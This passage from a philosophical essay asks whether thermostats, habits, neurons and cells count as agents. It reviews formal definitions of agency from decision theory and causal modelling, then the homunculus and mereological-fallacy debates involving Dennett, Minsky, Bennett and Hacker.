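The Go example is also less secure than the grid experiments, because Orseau and colleagues discuss it informally and nobody could do the full calculation, which requires knowing the best move in every position. Another difficulty is that "Work out the best move and play it" is itself a rule from positions to moves. An observer who ignores computing time can turn any goal into a rule by adding one general program for finding the best action, so the rule need never be longer than the goal by more than the length of that program. If the observer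 penalises slow computation instead, the penalty for finding the best action applies to rules but not to goals, and almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, which may be sensible but shows how much the answer depends on the weights.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows exactly how the machine works inside. They ask whether the observer can treat the machine's internal states as beliefs without contradiction, and they do not compare predictions.

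A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see everything that matters. It consists of hidden states of the world, actions, sensor readings, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. Biehl and Virgo say that a machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if someone can assign each of its internal states a belief (a probability for each hidden state) so that two conditions hold. Here, m is an internal state, ψ(m) is the belief assigned to it, ω(m) is the machine's output, and π* is the best policy in the decision problem.

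1. If a reading takes the machine from m to m′, then ψ(m′) must be the belief that Bayes' rule gives to someone who started with ψ(m) and got that reading.
2. The output must be the best action for that belief: ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

An agent, on this definition, is the machine together with the decision problem.

Their worked example, adapted from Sondik, is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the first of two hidden states is the true one. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If m starts at 0.5, the output is 2. Bayes' rule then changes m to 0.648 if the next reading is 1, or to 0.12 if it is 2. A second reading of 2 lowers m to about 0.105, which is below the threshold, so the output changes to 1.

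From the outside, this machine looks quite like a thermostat, since its output depends on whether one number is above or below a fixed value. The number, however, changes just as a rational belief would. The best policy in Sondik's problem takes future rewards into account, but the machine doesn't calculate them, because somebody has already worked out the threshold.

An ordinary thermostat can also meet the two conditions, though Biehl and Virgo do not discuss thermostats. We can interpret its two internal states, switch closed and switch open, as certainty that the room needs heat and certainty that it doesn't. We can then invent a decision problem in which a reading below 19.5 degrees always means that the room needs heat, a reading above 20.5 always means that it doesn't, and a reading in between means that nothing has changed since the last one. The reward is 1 for heating a room that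 needs it or leaving the heater off in a room that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Each reading then puts the switch in the position that Bayes' rule requires, and that position always produces the best action.

In that decision problem, it makes no difference whether the heater affects the room. An observer can therefore consistently interpret the thermostat as believing either that its heater works or that the heater does nothing. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent with each other but not correct, and their definition does not depend on the real surroundings. A thermostat connected to a cooler is therefore as much of an agent as one connected to a heater.

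The same method works for any deterministic machine with a finite number of internal states. The observer makes the hidden states copy the machine's own states and assigns a reward whenever the action matches what the machine does. Even a traffic light on a timer meets the definition. The definition is therefore useful for checking whether a particular set of beliefs and goals fits a machine, but it doesn't by itself separate agents from devices. Biehl and Virgo offer it only as one example of a precise definition, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

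### A goal for every fixed rule

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar result for systems that the observer sees only from outside. They study "as-if" agency, or behaving as though one were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more. They think a theory of agency should cover thermostats even if the sceptics are right about them, because we would still want to know in what sense a thermostat acts like an agent.

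In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment for the system, with a signal that marks success. The system never sees this signal, but its supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. Together, the environment and the signal form a *teleo-environment*, which represents what the system supposedly believes and wants.

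Here π is the system's policy, E is the teleo-environment, and S(π, E) is the probability that success happens at least once. The policy is optimal for E if S(π, E) ≥ S(π′, E) for every other policy π′. If π is the only optimal policy, E *specifies* π, and anyone who knows the supposed goal and beliefs can work out exactly what the system will do.

This gives an exact sense in which a thermostat acts as though it were an agent: there is a teleo-environment for which its switching rule is the best possible policy. But this condition is easy to meet. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a teleo-environment can specify a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. To build one for the thermostat, imagine a world that offers a chance of success as long as the switch closes below 19.5 degrees, opens above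 20.5 and otherwise stays as it is, and no chance after the first departure from this rule. A thermostat with a jammed switch is just as rational in a world where success requires a jammed switch. A system with only one possible output has only one policy, so any teleo-environment specifies it. Dennett's lectern, described as wanting only to stay where it is, is such a system.

The theorem challenges any attempt to recognise agents by their behaviour, including, as McGregor and colleagues say, the approach of Orseau and colleagues. A preference for short descriptions answers the challenge at least in part. The contrived goal for the thermostat has to contain the whole switching rule, so its description cannot be much shorter than the rule's own, and it adds little to the goals' score. The goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" does not contain the rule, so its description can be shorter and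 it can add more to the score. Someone who rejected the preference for short descriptions would have no way to tell the two goals apart. McGregor and colleagues agree that their framework is missing something, since it specifies which beliefs an observer may attribute but not which are more natural or useful. They suspect that it will rarely help to explain a real agent by its belief that it must act exactly as it does.

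Even for one system, the observer can usually choose among many teleo-environments, and what the system seems to believe depends on what it seems to want. Suppose a system's first move either succeeds and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y, and the system cannot tell which. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B would bring success in Y. Even if X is 90% likely, a system that wants to succeed at least once should do B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who saw it do B might conclude that it was sure of being in Y. For this reason, the beliefs that McGregor and colleagues attribute follow a slightly odd version of Bayes' rule, in which the system updates on each new reading and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

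A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and at least one of those must do as well as the mixture, so the random policy is never the only best choice. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns at random angles therefore has no goal that specifies its behaviour. This can change if the observer compares a random policy only with policies that have equally little memory. In a simplified version of a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver must leave the road at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He leaves too early if he always turns off and misses both exits if he never does. If he turns off with probability ½ each time, he succeeds one time in four, and no other memoryless policy does as well.

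McGregor and colleagues also warn that when they attribute beliefs to a system, they are not claiming that it thinks about them. For example, a person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without having the belief that the square of that number is 49. Both beliefs describe the same jar in the same state, and their framework cannot tell them apart.

### Whether the rule would change

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the test of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does. It might therefore count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since the rock is then perfectly suited to stopping the water. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its behaviour already has such a short description that mentioning a goal can't shorten it. A thermostat's switch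 is close to such a case.

Their own definition, mentioned earlier, is that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would pass because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money.

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. If the mouse learns this, for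 instance over many trials, and starts to choose left, that is evidence that it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues make the test exact by drawing a causal diagram of the mouse's choice D, its position X and the cheese it gets, U. Each variable has a mechanism, written D̃, X̃ and Ũ, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. D̃ is the mouse's rule for choosing, X̃ includes how slippery the ice is, and Ũ includes where the cheese usually is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether D̃ changes too.

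- **Is D a decision?** D̃ should respond to a change in Ũ, and it should stop responding if the experimenter cuts D off from its effects. If the mouse's choice made no difference to where it went, it would have no reason to adapt to the cheese.
- **What does the mouse want for its own sake?** The experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Its interest in the cheese doesn't depend on anything further, so the cheese is the goal.

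For a thermostat, D is the position of the switch, D̃ is the switching rule, and the mechanism to change is the switch's effect on the room's temperature. Kenton and colleagues consider changing that effect from heating to cooling. As the table shows, whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on what one includes in the system. The first two rows come from their paper, and the others apply the same definition to earlier examples.

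| System | What happens to its rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A thermostat whose heater now cools | Nothing | Not an agent |
| The same thermostat together with its designers, who know about the change | They would have built it with a different rule | Agent |
| A thermostat that learns by trial and error | It reverses after enough failures | Agent |
| A finished Go network, after a change in the rules of Go | Nothing | Not an agent |
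| The Go network together with the training that produced it | Training under the new rules gives a different network | Agent |

Kenton and colleagues think that an analysis of a simple agent should often include the process that created it, because much of the agent's goal-directedness comes from that process. This is close to Dretske's view that the thermostat's strip turns on a heater because an engineer knew how the strip would bend. However, the argument risks proving too much, because it also applies to spoons. If soup were much thinner, makers would make spoons deeper, so a spoon together with its makers also counts as an agent. Nobody would conclude from this that the spoon has a goal. Classifying the larger system as an agent seems to show mainly that designers are agents, which we already knew.

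For the thermostat alone, the test gives the answer that Sotala's critic would want, but it does not require planning. A thermostat that learns by trial and error passes although it never predicts anything. The test requires the ability to change policy, the third of the five abilities set out earlier. A planner usually passes quickly if it learns about the change, which is easy to arrange with people because we can tell them.

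The Go network counts as an agent under the test of Orseau and colleagues, because a short goal explains its moves very well. It doesn't count as one under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the finished network will go on pursuing that goal by the old rules even after they have changed. It probably makes sense to treat the network as an agent when predicting an ordinary game, but not when predicting how it will cope with new rules.

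The result also depends on which variables the experimenter measures. If the experimenter leaves out a real decision, the procedure labels its effects as decisions instead. For example, records of heating systems over fifty years might show that thermostats changed whenever heaters did. If the records left out the designers, the procedure would attribute the designers' decisions to the thermostats.

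The number of agents the procedure finds can also depend on which variables the diagram includes. Some learning programs contain an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. When the diagram includes all the variables, the procedure finds two agents. The actor chooses actions based on the critic's estimates, and the critic tries to make those estimates match the actual rewards. When the diagram leaves out some of the inner variables, the procedure finds only one agent, which tries to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams as accurate. They also report that the procedure fails when a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, because it identifies them as a single agent.

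### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this sort of dependence is unavoidable. They take the general definition of agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues and divide its three conditions into four. Checking each condition requires making a choice first, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

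| Condition | What the observer must settle | How this affects the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | What belongs to the system | It may be only the sensor and switch, or it may include the heater |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include in the account | The action may begin with the switch or with the person who designed it |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | Even a broken thermostat that always gives 20 degrees could have the goal of giving 20 degrees |
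| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | The switch responds to the temperature, but the rule never changes |

Their argument is short:

1. A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions.
2. Whether it meets each condition depends on a choice that the observer must make first, and this choice is arbitrary.
3. So whether it has agency depends on arbitrary choices.

They support the second premise one condition at a time. For boundaries, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For goals, they cite a result about inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because then no action is better than any other. To rule this out, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference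 for simple explanations. The weights in Orseau and colleagues' formula include such a principle.

Even if the choice of frame is arbitrary, whether a thermostat is an agent can still have a real answer within each frame. One person may pick a frame in which it is an agent and another a frame in which it isn't, without either being mistaken. Similarly, a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Once someone has chosen a frame, whether the thermostat is an agent doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

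The comparison with motion makes the theory seem a little more precise than it is. Abel and colleagues do not yet have anything like the exact rules physicists use to convert a speed from one frame to another. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim for later work.

Some comparisons hold in more than one frame, though. By a loose standard, a system adapts if its outputs change with its inputs, and by a strict one, it adapts only if its rule changes with experience. A plain timer meets neither standard, a thermostat meets only the loose one, and the rat with two levers meets both. By either standard, the thermostat is no more adaptive than the rat and no less adaptive than the timer.

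The word "arbitrary" also seems too strong, because people have reasons for choosing one frame over another. Someone who wants to know why the house is cold should include the heater in the system, since it may have failed. Someone who wants to know whether the device will still work with a new heater should ask whether its rule can change. Abel and colleagues don't settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's approach could supply a principle of preferring the frame that predicts or explains the most. With that principle, and a particular kind of prediction in mind, people can choose the wrong frame.

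Sotala and his critic can be understood as using different frames. Even if they shared one, they could still disagree about whether a particular habit would change if it stopped bringing relief, and they would have to observe the habit to find out.

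## Attributing beliefs and goals to the parts of a mind

Calling a habit an agent raises problems that don't arise for a thermostat, because a habit is part of a person who already has beliefs and goals. If the parts of a mind are as clever as the whole, it isn't clear what they explain. Some philosophers also think it makes no sense to say that a part of someone believes or wants anything, even if the person does.

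### The homunculus regress

Suppose someone explains eyesight by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where something looks at it. If this inner viewer sees the way people do, we have to explain *its* eyesight too, and adding another viewer inside it won't help. Philosophers call such a viewer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The blog Conscious Entities notes that people traditionally regard this kind of explanation as fatally flawed, because it doesn't explain how the little man does it.

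Dennett thought homunculi were acceptable as long as each was less clever than the thing it helped to explain. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he described how a programmer might design a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee, then divides each of their tasks among simpler subsystems. Eventually the subsystems only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett summed this up as replacing the little man with a committee.

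William Lycan, another American philosopher, developed the idea in *Consciousness* (1987) under the name "homunctionalism". He rejected the common picture of two levels, a program and the hardware that runs it. A nerve cell is hardware to a psychologist who studies memory, but a biochemist can treat "nerve cell" as a role and ask which molecules fill it. Lycan also required that a part exist in order to do its job. Otherwise a bucket of water in the sun might briefly count as having a mind if its molecules happened to move in a pattern that matched the workings of a brain.

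### One chess move at three levels

A simple chess program can show how such a decomposition works. The program considers each of its possible moves and each possible reply, so it is strategic in the stronger sense, though only slightly. Suppose its queen can take a pawn or its knight can retreat.

At the top level, we can say that the program retreats the knight because it expects to lose its queen if it takes the pawn. One level down, the program has three parts. A *lister* writes out the moves and replies. A *scorer* adds up what each side has captured, counting 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen. A *chooser* assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, and picks its move accordingly.

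| Move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Takes the queen | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Moves a rook | 1 |
| Knight retreats | Takes a pawn | −1 |
| Knight retreats | Moves a rook | 0 |

Taking the pawn is therefore worth −8 and retreating is worth −1, so the chooser retreats the knight.

At the third level, the chooser consists of a *comparer* and a loop that goes through the list. The comparer subtracts the second of two numbers from the first and outputs whether the result is below zero. For −8 and −1 the result is −7, so the second number is larger. The program uses the comparer three times, once on the replies to each of the two moves and once on the moves themselves. The comparer contains no information about chess, so it would work just as well on two prices, and a small electronic circuit can do its job.

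On Dennett's account, the lowest parts must work without foresight, as the comparer does. If the comparer needed to anticipate the opponent, the program's foresight would still be unexplained, and someone would have to break the comparer down into simpler parts too. So anyone using this method to explain how people plan will end up with parts that do their jobs without planning, and that therefore don't count as agents on the strong reading.

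Higher-level parts of a mind may still plan. Sotala's essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) describes a "default planning subagent", which tries to find the best action and take it, and "protectors", which can overrule it to avoid something that once went badly. Sotala can consistently say that the planning subagent plans, but he then needs to explain how it does so in terms of less capable parts.

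A part may also have abilities that it doesn't use in its role within the whole. Before electronic computers, offices employed clerks to do sums by hand. A clerk could plan a holiday while comparing two numbers, and an explanation of the office's results can leave out the planning.

Clever homunculi can be useful for explaining something other than cleverness. Suppose that one subagent wants to go to a party, another wants to stay at home, and both are as intelligent as the person they belong to. Positing these subagents doesn't explain how the person plans, but it might explain why the person keeps changing their mind. Sotala's essay mostly uses subagents this way, to explain why people keep up habits they think they should drop. Schwartz's "inner beings" could likewise help to explain a client's inner conflicts, though not the client's intelligence. This limitation is related to PJ Eby's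 later charge that subagents are a bad reduction of the mind.

### Minsky's agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, defined an "agent" as a process that does something so simple that it needs "no mind or thought at all". One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder turns on three others, Begin, Add and End, and Add in turn uses Find, Get and Put. By itself, Builder only switches other agents on and off. Builder and everything it controls form what Minsky called an *agency*, which can build a tower.

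Minsky's definition requires even less than the weak reading, on which an agent uses feedback to pursue a goal. A process that switches others on in a fixed order needn't compare anything with a target, so a plain timer could be one of Minsky's agents. Sotala's critic could accept everything Minsky wrote about these processes and object only to calling them "agents".

Minsky's agencies, by contrast, exploit one another. In a passage that Sotala's essay quotes, Minsky was getting sleepy over a problem, so he imagined that a competitor, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. His angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working, even though that kind of problem had never interested Challenger. Minsky wrote that his agency for Work had "exploited Anger to stop Sleep". He thought evolution had removed the direct connections between agencies because we would soon wear our bodies out if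 Work could simply turn off Sleep. Agencies therefore have to learn about one another's dispositions and find indirect ways to use them, much as people do when they exploit each other.

Minsky's example of staying awake by imagining a rival may not be strategic in the strongest sense, even though it sounds that way. If he had once thought about a rival by chance and found himself wide awake, the learning rule that describes the rat and its levers would make him more likely to have the same thought the next time he was sleepy. Nothing inside him would have had to predict what Anger would do. Someone who decides to stay awake by imagining a rival is certainly planning, but then the planner is the whole person. Minsky switches between the person and the parts when he writes that "you", or rather "your agencies", have to learn what works.

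Dennett's homunculi and Minsky's agents both eventually break down into parts that a machine could replace. Minsky nevertheless told Brockman (1996), in *Intuition Pumps*, that Dennett didn't understand the society-of-mind theory, though he also called Dennett the best living philosopher.

### Personal and subpersonal explanations

Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), was stricter than *Brainstorms* about which words apply to parts. Suppose someone touches a hot stove and pulls their hand away. If we ask why, they can say that it hurt. If we ask how they knew it hurt, they have nothing to add, because they didn't work it out from anything. Dennett called this the *personal* level of explanation, and he thought it could go no further. We can also describe how receptors in the skin send signals through the spinal cord to the arm muscles, but this is a *subpersonal* explanation,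 about nerves and muscles that are not themselves in pain.

People describe subagents in both personal and subpersonal terms. "Part of me wants to protect me from this memory" is a personal explanation, while "confusion once brought relief, so it became more likely" is subpersonal. Both could be good explanations of the same behaviour, but there is a risk of applying questions that suit one to the other. It makes sense to ask what a person would do if their plan failed, but not what a learned association would do, because it has no plan.

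By 1978, Dennett was using personal-level words such as "rememberer" and "overseer" for subpersonal parts, at least temporarily. He thought this was safe as long as somebody eventually replaced the words with a description of a machine.

### The mereological fallacy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett (not the Jonathan Bennett who proposed the unity condition) and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that this borrowing is never safe. They accused neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which is ascribing to a part of an animal what makes sense only for the whole animal, for example by saying that the brain thinks, knows or wants something. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes.

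Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, traced the point to Aristotle, who wrote that to say the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A sentence has to make sense before it can be true or false.
2. It makes sense to say that something believes or wants only if it makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in ways that show belief or desire.
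3. A person who believes that the cat is under the sofa can go and look there, and can look puzzled if there is no cat. It makes no sense to describe a part of a brain as doing any of this.
4. So "this part of the brain believes that the cat is under the sofa" makes no sense.

Calling the sentence meaningless is stronger than calling it false. A brain scan might have shown a false sentence to be true, but no experiment could count for or against a meaningless one, just as we couldn't find out whether the number seven is heavy by weighing it. The second premise allows that people sometimes hide what they believe or feel. Bennett and Hacker accept that someone can be in pain and hide it, but only because pain is the kind of thing that people can also show.

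Describing a computer in psychological terms doesn't commit this fallacy, because a computer isn't part of an animal. Bennett and Hacker still think it is wrong to say that computers literally remember or calculate, and that taking the brain for a computer and then crediting it with thoughts is "doubly mistaken". They also remark that describing a thermostat as "sort of believing" that the house is too hot adds nothing to engineering. Dennett would probably agree, since he had called such descriptions a crutch.

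A habit isn't a physical part of a person, but Aristotle's version of the point applies to habits too. He wrote that it is better to say that a man pities, learns or thinks *with* his soul than that his soul does. On this view, someone who says that part of them wants to stay at home means only that they are inclined both to go and to stay, and this paraphrase loses little. The "confuser" is harder to paraphrase, because the person isn't inclined to be confused and doesn't do it on purpose. The best paraphrase is probably that they tend to become confused when they think about something unpleasant, which is close to how Sotala's critic would describe it.

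Dennett said that he had made many of Bennett and Hacker's points some 30 years before them, according to *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, Metapsychology's review of the book that collects their exchange. Bennett and Hacker answered that he had drawn a different distinction. In 1969, he had denied that pain is a property of the brain because pains are mental and brain processes are mechanical. Their distinction is between wholes and parts, and it applies to machines as well. An aeroplane flies and its engines don't, although flying is entirely mechanical. Some mental words also apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

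### "Sort of" believing

Dennett agreed that no part of a brain has fully fledged beliefs, but replied that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing, deciding and believing to justify extending those words to them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she really understands what doctors are. In the same way, he thought, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. This fits his answer to the regress. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes him as applying the intentional stance to the brain and attributing ever simpler psychological abilities to its parts.

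Bennett and Hacker were not convinced. The child can say "Daddy is a doctor", and when asked where the doctor is, she can say "In there" and point to her father's office. She therefore meets some of the normal tests for having the belief, while a part of a brain meets none. They wrote that a brain sort of believes things only in the sense that it is sort of an ocean, because it has waves. They also asked whether a sort-of belief gives a part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

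One of their targets was research on patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed such a patient a picture of a chicken's claw that reached only his left hemisphere and a picture of a snowy scene that reached only his right. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere mostly controls. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

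Researchers explained that the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, didn't know about the snow and made up a reason for choosing the shovel. Bennett and Hacker replied that this explanation merely redescribes the facts in misleading words. In their view, cutting the fibres separates functions that normally work together, and saying that a hemisphere knows something explains nothing further.

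This seems too quick. From "the left hemisphere doesn't know about the snow", we can predict that the patient can't name the scene aloud but can pick out a sledge with his left hand. Pointing to the right thing was also part of the evidence that the child had a belief. Bennett and Hacker can fairly say that the patient, not his hemisphere, does the pointing. But then the patient seems to both know and not know about the snow, and the easiest way to remove the contradiction is to say which half of his brain has the information.

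Bennett and Hacker accepted using old words in new ways. They approved of comparing electricity with flowing water, for example, because the comparison led to a testable mathematical theory. Their better objection was that the intentional stance had produced nothing comparable in neuroscience.

Dopamine neurons are one candidate. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reviewed recordings from these cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. This is what one would predict if their firing represents the error term in the learning rule for the rat's levers, extended to include the value of what comes next. Neuroscientists say the cells signal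 the difference between the reward and the "expected" reward.

Bennett and Hacker could answer that "expected" is a technical term here and has little to do with what people do when they expect a parcel. That may be right, but anyone who defines "agent" precisely can defend calling a habit an agent in the same way. *Do Brains Think?*, an assessment of their argument, finds the most powerful objection in the naturalism of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who saw no firm boundary between truths about meanings and truths about the world. If he was right, a successful science of the brain could change what it makes sense to say about brains. Bennett and Hacker replied that nobody cites the success of zoology to confirm that vixens are female, but zoologists did change which animals count as fish.

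### Dennett's second thoughts about neurons

In 2008, Dennett wrote that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". He still thought that a machine could replace a neuron and that the method in *Brainstorms* was basically right. But he regretted the picture of the brain as a committee, with clear reporting lines and members who do as they are told.

That picture fits computers, in which every circuit gets the electricity it needs however it performs. A circuit has nothing to gain or lose, and Dennett suspected that this is why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. He came to think that neurons, by contrast, have to compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did. The cells that connect with others most effectively win, and they use chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin to gain influence over their networks. He compared most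 of the body's other cells to sterile worker ants, which do their jobs without competing. Dennett didn't think that competing made neurons conscious, since athlete's foot would then be conscious too. In the Big Think interview *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he described a neuron as ultimately a machine but also a selfish little agent with purposes of its own.

People often associate this change with Dennett's 2013 talk *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, in which he still defended the view that the brain is a computer, though one very unlike a laptop. He described an experiment in which Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together. The areas of cortex that had represented the two fingers separately shrank, freeing some of the cortex for other uses, and recovered after he removed the stitches. Dennett asked why idle neurons are so eager to take on new work. He answered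 that an unemployed neuron stops getting the chemicals it needs, loses its receptors for them, and eventually dies. He concluded that we should treat neurons as "micro-agents" and ask what they gain from the work.

He went further in a talk at Oxford the same year, transcribed in *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they*, where he suggested that some neurons may have gone "feral" and regained some of the resourcefulness of their free-living ancestors. New Savanna's *Has Dennett undercut his own position* (2015) calls this hypothesis jaw-dropping and notes that Dennett himself admitted it was highly speculative.

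Attributing goals to a neuron doesn't restart the regress. The neuron wants energy and influence and isn't trying to win at chess, so we can explain a chess player's foresight by the activity of neurons without assuming that neurons have foresight. We can then explain the neuron's own goals chemically. In the office of clerks, we could ignore what the clerks wanted, but Dennett now claims that their ambitions help explain how the office works.

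Reorganisation after an injury or a change of use is only weak evidence for this claim. Muscles shrink with disuse and grow with exercise, but nobody infers that muscle fibres are looking for work. Dennett counted most cells outside the brain as obedient workers. To show that neurons are different, he would need evidence that they compete and that the brain depends on their competition, not just that they decline without work.

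### Cells with agendas

Dennett later joined the biologist Michael Levin in applying the word "agent" to living cells in general. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) observe that biologists constantly describe what cells do in terms of functions, such as copying DNA or finding food, but don't believe this commits them to saying that cells have purposes. Levin and Dennett think biologists should be less shy about saying so. They regard cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones", in the words of their subtitle. SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) stresses that Levin and Dennett don't claim such simple systems are conscious.

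Their main argument is practical. According to El Dispensador's *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they warn that bioengineers who treat cells like "dumb bricks" will try to micromanage them into working organs and fail. Levin's own laboratory has produced evidence that cells need less instruction than one might suppose. In 2012, Vaibhav Pai, Levin and their colleagues changed the voltage across the membranes of cells in frog embryos, and eyes grew in unusual places, including the gut and the tail, without the experimenters having to direct each cell.

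But we can describe this result equally well from the design stance. A programmer who sorts a list with a single command doesn't have to say where each item goes, because somebody has already written the procedure. The voltage may likewise start an eye-building procedure that evolution has supplied. The experiment shows that the tissue can do a lot in response to a simple signal, but not that any cell is trying to build an eye.

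Levin and Dennett measure an agent's sophistication by the scale of its goals. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), they say that a single cell has goals roughly the size of one cell and "limited memory and anticipation capacity", and that cells can combine into tissues, brains and animals that pursue bigger goals. But the size of a goal is a poor guide to how strategic an agent is. A thermostat that controls the heating of a whole street has a bigger goal than one that controls a single room, but it is no better at planning.

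Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose a different measure, which is how efficiently a living system searches for solutions to a problem. For example, if a cell that wanders blindly needs 1,000 seconds to find food and a real cell needs 10, the real cell is 100 times as efficient. Experimenters can measure this, but efficient search doesn't require foresight. *E. coli* does much better than a blind wanderer simply by tumbling less often while conditions are improving.

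An objection to the whole approach predates the essay. "The Mark of the Cognitive" (2013), by the philosophers Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison, ties cognition to actions explained by the system's reasons. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its receptors affect its motors, and evolution explains that connection, but it doesn't follow that the bacterium has a reason to swim. Levin and Dennett would presumably answer that reasons come in degrees, like everything else in their account. That reply works if one already accepts Dennett's view of the thermostat, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Dretske that a belief must matter to the system that has it.

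Bennett and Hacker's argument applies more clearly to neurons than to bacteria. A neuron is part of an animal, so saying that it wants something would commit the fallacy of ascribing to a part what belongs to the whole. A bacterium is a whole organism, so saying that it wants sugar avoids that fallacy, although Bennett and Hacker might still think it doesn't behave enough like a person for the word "wants" to make sense.

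### Strategy or selection?

Even if neurons compete, they may not be strategic. Sotala's essay describes a theory on which systems in the brain send "bids" for actions to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select what the body does next. If a velociraptor bursts into a restaurant, the hunger system's bid to keep eating loses to the threat system's bid to run. A strategic bidder at an auction who thinks a vase is worth £100 may bid only £61 because they expect the others to drop out at £60. The theory doesn't require the hunger system to adjust its bid to what it expects the other systems to bid. Its bid can be a signal that gets stronger as the animal gets hungrier.

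Some competition among neurons is just a matter of which ones survive. In a normal chick embryo, roughly half of the neurons that grow towards the muscles of a leg die before hatching. Margaret Hollyday and Viktor Hamburger reported in 1976 that when they grafted an extra leg onto an embryo, more of these neurons survived. The usual explanation is that muscles supply a limited amount of something the neurons need, and a neuron that gets too little of it dies. A neuron can survive by happening to grow to the right place at the right time.

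Selection can produce strategic creatures, such as humans, but it is hard to see how selection within a single brain could. Natural selection accumulates improvements because survivors reproduce and their offspring vary. Mature neurons don't divide, and Dennett himself wrote that they "do not dream of multiplying". A neuron that outlasts its neighbours leaves no descendants to inherit the traits that helped it survive. It might have inherited such traits from free-living ancestors, as the "feral" hypothesis suggests, but its genes reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm. Evolution would therefore tend to preserve a neuron's selfishness only where it didn't harm the animal.

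Neurons also adjust during their lifetimes. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and her colleagues used a drug to silence cultured rat cortical neurons. After two days, the neurons had become more sensitive to the signals they received. When a drug instead made the neurons fire too much, they became less sensitive, and their firing rates fell back towards normal. Each cell seems to hold its activity near a set point, as a thermostat holds a temperature, so there is a good case for calling a neuron an agent on the weak reading. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a neuron is always trying to gain influence, because such a neuron would have no obvious reason to reduce its own activity.

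## Whether calling a part an agent leads to false predictions

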